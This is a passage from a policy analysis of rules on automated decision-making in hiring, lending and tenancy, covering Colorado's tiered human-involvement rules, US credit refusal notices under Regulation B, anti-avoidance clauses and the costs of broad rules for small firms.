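The Colorado Privacy Act's rules use three levels of human participation instead of a single boundary. A firm may refuse an opt-out request only at the top level, "human involved" processing, and must then give the person certain information. The act doesn't protect job applicants, so the rejected warehouse supervisor could not opt out, but people who apply to rent a home could.

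Graded rules reduce the reward for a small change in form. Bank capital rules are a rough precedent, since they require more capital for riskier assets. Suppose a letting company scores prospective tenants with software, and honouring opt-outs would cost it $80,000 a year and providing the information $20,000. Nominal review would save the company $100,000 a year under a law that stopped applying as soon as anyone reviewed the results. It would save nothing under Colorado's three levels, because it doesn't reach the top level.

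The top boundary is the weak point because the company can still save $80,000 by claiming that its employee meaningfully considered each case, and only the company has the evidence. More levels would make each step smaller but create more boundaries to argue about. Grading may be a good way to reduce avoidance, but its effect on firms' conduct is untested.

### American credit notices

A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify her of its decision. These rules apply whether software, a loan officer or both made the decision, so a bank that adds a nominal reviewer to its scoring system owes the same notice as before.

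Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender cannot just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies when a firm bases a refusal "in whole or in part" on a consumer report, such as a credit agency's file. The lender must then identify the agency and, if it used a credit score, disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Employers that use consumer reports must also give notices.

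Regulation B's official commentary addresses the pipeline problem. If a scoring system rejects an applicant before anyone reads her file, the lender's stated reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer considered. If her score falls in a middle band and an officer refuses her after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender therefore cannot use its officers' careful work on applicants who got past the software to explain why the software rejected others.

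To escape the duty, a lender would have to avoid refusing applicants. It could show an offer only to people its model expects to approve, so that the others never apply. It could also make a less generous counteroffer, which is not an adverse action under Regulation B if the applicant accepts it, though a separate notice on pricing may then apply. These are real gaps, but neither depends on the role a human plays in the decision. The closest counterpart to this rule in banking is the leverage ratio, because it ignores the risk weights that banks could manipulate.

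#### Finding the reasons in a model

Regulation B's commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. These invented figures use a pass mark of 60:

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Gap from first average | Gap from second average |
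|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 22 | 30 | 28 | 8 | 6 |
| Existing debt | 14 | 20 | 26 | 6 | 12 |
| Time in job | 8 | 11 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 44 | 61 | 68 | | |

The first method ranks payment history highest, and the second ranks existing debt highest. Both rankings are defensible, but they would lead the applicant to work on different problems.

The problem is harder when factors interact. Suppose a machine-learning model penalises debt only if the applicant has a new job. Either reducing her debt or staying longer in her job might reverse a refusal, so neither factor accounts for a fixed share of it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator for consumer credit, told lenders in May 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. A lender that cannot identify those reasons cannot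 lawfully use the model to decide credit applications.

In September 2023, the CFPB warned that lenders may not choose the closest reason on Regulation B's sample forms when the real reason is something else. The forms list common reasons, and lenders had often treated the lists as complete. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

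#### The compliance record

In January 2025 the CFPB reported that its examiners had found lenders using models with more than 1,000 variables and had told lenders to test whether their methods produced accurate reasons. Examiners choose which lenders to inspect, so such reports don't show how often notices are wrong.

People can give false reasons for their decisions too. In November 2023 the CFPB fined Citibank $24.5 million after finding that staff had refused credit cards to people they took to be Armenian American and had given some of them false explanations. The notice duty did not prevent the discrimination, and the false explanations may have made it harder to detect.

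These failures in the quality of explanations are serious, but a lender that gives a poor reason has still told the applicant that it refused her application and given her something to check. However, the notice doesn't give her a right to human review, and an accurate reason may not help her if the model was wrong to rely on it.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one that treated some vendors' worker scores as consumer reports. That made it less clear when an employer that buys such a score must give notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The duty to explain credit refusals, however, comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance cannot remove it.

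Colorado has borrowed heavily from these notices. The August draft requires firms to give specific principal reasons and disclose any factor that led to automatic denial. A firm that cannot explain how its software influenced the decision does not comply. In one example, "credit score and length of employment" counts as specific enough. This may repeat the old weakness, since a credit score is the result of other factors.

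NetChoice, an internet industry group, wanted firms that comply with existing rules, such as those on lenders' notices, to be exempt from additional regulation. The draft grants this only in part. A lender can send a single federal notice, but must add instructions for getting details of the software and its data, and explain the applicant's rights to correction and human review. These additions would fill one of the main gaps in the federal system.

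### Discrimination law

Discrimination law also applies whether a person or software makes the decision, and it may cover the software's vendor as well as the firm that uses it. In Mobley v Workday, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue claims against Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

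To escape liability, a firm has to change who gets selected or show that its criteria are justified. But the law does little for a person whose CV the software misread for reasons unrelated to race, sex or another protected characteristic. Claims based on a rule's unequal effects also require data about many applicants. Federal support for such claims has weakened. A presidential order of April 2025 directed agencies to give them low priority, and that November the CFPB moved to remove them from Regulation B. State laws still apply, and people can still sue under other federal statutes.

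### Anti-avoidance clauses

An anti-avoidance clause for automated decisions might let a regulator disregard a human step that has no material effect on outcomes. California's 2024 draft included a narrower clause that barred businesses from using spreadsheets and similar exempt tools to circumvent the rules. Its example was a formula that determines which employees a business will dismiss.

General anti-avoidance rules have reduced tax avoidance, but they work less well when the statute seems to permit the arrangement. If a law rewards a firm for adding a reviewer, the firm would have a strong argument that the law permits what it did. An anti-avoidance clause should therefore depend on the reviewer's effect, not the firm's motive. A regulator would still have to discover the arrangement before applying the clause.

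### A burden on the firm

If the firm bears the burden of proof, it loses when nobody knows whether a reviewer affected the decision. This burden helped defeat Uber in Amsterdam, and Colorado's presumption would place it on the firm from the start. The firm could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which a nominal reviewer would have to fabricate.

The presumption's weak point is that firms can easily invent such evidence. A burden of proof also has no effect until somebody challenges the decision. Only the Attorney General can enforce Colorado's act, and Crenshaw reports that the office wrote in its cover letter to the interim draft that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. Until 2030, firms will also usually get 60 days to correct a violation that the Attorney General considers curable. The presumption may therefore be a good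 rule for deciding cases but have little effect on firms that don't expect to face enforcement.

### Mandatory records and tests

Colorado's August draft would make firms keep a record of each review that a person requests. The record would have to include the reviewer's identity and training, the times, the available evidence and a written justification. Country-by-country tax reports are the closest precedent, and they did little to change the behavior of the most aggressive firms.

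These records would provide information about the first decision only if the person requested a review, and a firm could keep its best reviewers for those cases. A regulator interested in nominal review would also need logs from the original decisions.

A firm could pass a planted-error test only by having attentive reviewers or by cheating. The closest precedent in banking is a regulator's comparison of predicted defaults with actual ones. No law compared here requires planted-error tests, so it is unknown how well they would resist gaming if they were legally required. They also cover only the files that reach a reviewer.

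### The case against broad functional rules

One argument against broad rules is that they can cover simple tools. Suppose a charity in Denver has 40 applicants for a driving job, and its online form rejects anyone without a licence. On Marmor and colleagues' reading, this check could count as automated decision-making technology. Zweifel-Keegan points out that Colorado's act has no size threshold and covers nonprofits. If notices, a request system and a trained reviewer cost the charity $4,000, it would pay $100 per applicant. A retailer with 10,000 applicants would pay 40 cents each for the same system. The charity might reasonably go back to paper forms, which would not benefit the charity or its applicants.

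The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned that the definitions could cover a very broad range of ordinary business activity. CCIA feared that the ambiguity would disrupt routine operations and discourage innovation. In California, some businesses similarly complained that the rules might cover software firms had used for decades.

Uncertainty can also discourage good conduct. Under an influence test, a firm that pays people to read every application may not learn whether this makes a legal difference until a regulator examines how its reviewers used the scores. The firm might decide to save the money and send everyone a notice instead. Applicants would then get less attention, and if nearly every rejection came with a notice, they might stop reading them.

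Some of the costs come from specific requirements in the rules. Under Colorado's interim draft, a firm must identify its data sources by name and is presumed to know where its vendors got their data. If relevant data are held elsewhere, it has fifteen days to list every third party that holds them. Crenshaw argues that firms with many vendors cannot do this, and objects that the state has published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Technology, banking and other business groups also complained about conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

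These objections are strongest for small firms, simple checks and data that a firm cannot trace. They are weaker for a large employer that ranks thousands of people, because it knows that its ranking determines whose files get read. The interim draft already lets firms rebut the presumption with a consistently applied hard cut-off, which should help the charity. Crenshaw wants the act to entirely exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria. That would give the charity more certainty, but it would also exempt a retailer whose analysts had chosen four filters to reproduce an old ranking.

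### Which combinations cover the gaps

An influence test would work well alongside a notice requirement that applies whether a person or software makes the decision. Every rejected applicant would learn the main reasons and whether software scored or screened her, without first having to prove that it did. The more expensive duty to provide human review could then depend on the software's influence on the decision. The firm would have less to gain from disputing that influence, because it would owe the notice either way.

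Criteria for reviewers need to be paired with planted-error tests, which check whether reviewers are paying attention. A firm could still pass those tests by sending a good reviewer very few files, so a rule on screening is also needed. Treating every exclusion made before a person reads the file as an automated decision would close that gap. The firm could then choose between reading more files and offering excluded applicants a real appeal.

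A burden of proof works better when the firm must create records at the time of the decision. A reviewer's independent judgement, entered before the AI's score appears, is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. An inspector could plant errors in a sample of files to check whether reviewers read them before entering their judgements.

Precise exemptions could protect small firms and simple tools if backed by an anti-avoidance clause. A licence check would be exempt, but a set of filters designed to reproduce a score would not. The regulator could compare the filters' results with the old ranking without having to prove the analysts' intent. Discrimination law would still apply to an exempt filter that excluded one group without good reason.

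Much of this would be cheap for the retailer with 10,000 applicants. At the earlier figures, the appeals and a test of one recruiter would together cost about $3,000. Notices, explanations and records would add to that, but the total would probably stay well below the cost of reading every application at the start. The charity in Denver could not spread those costs over as many people, so a sensible law would require the tests only of employers that reject large numbers of people. Some employers would then try to stay just under the threshold, for instance by splitting recruitment among subsidiaries, so the law would have to count related companies together.
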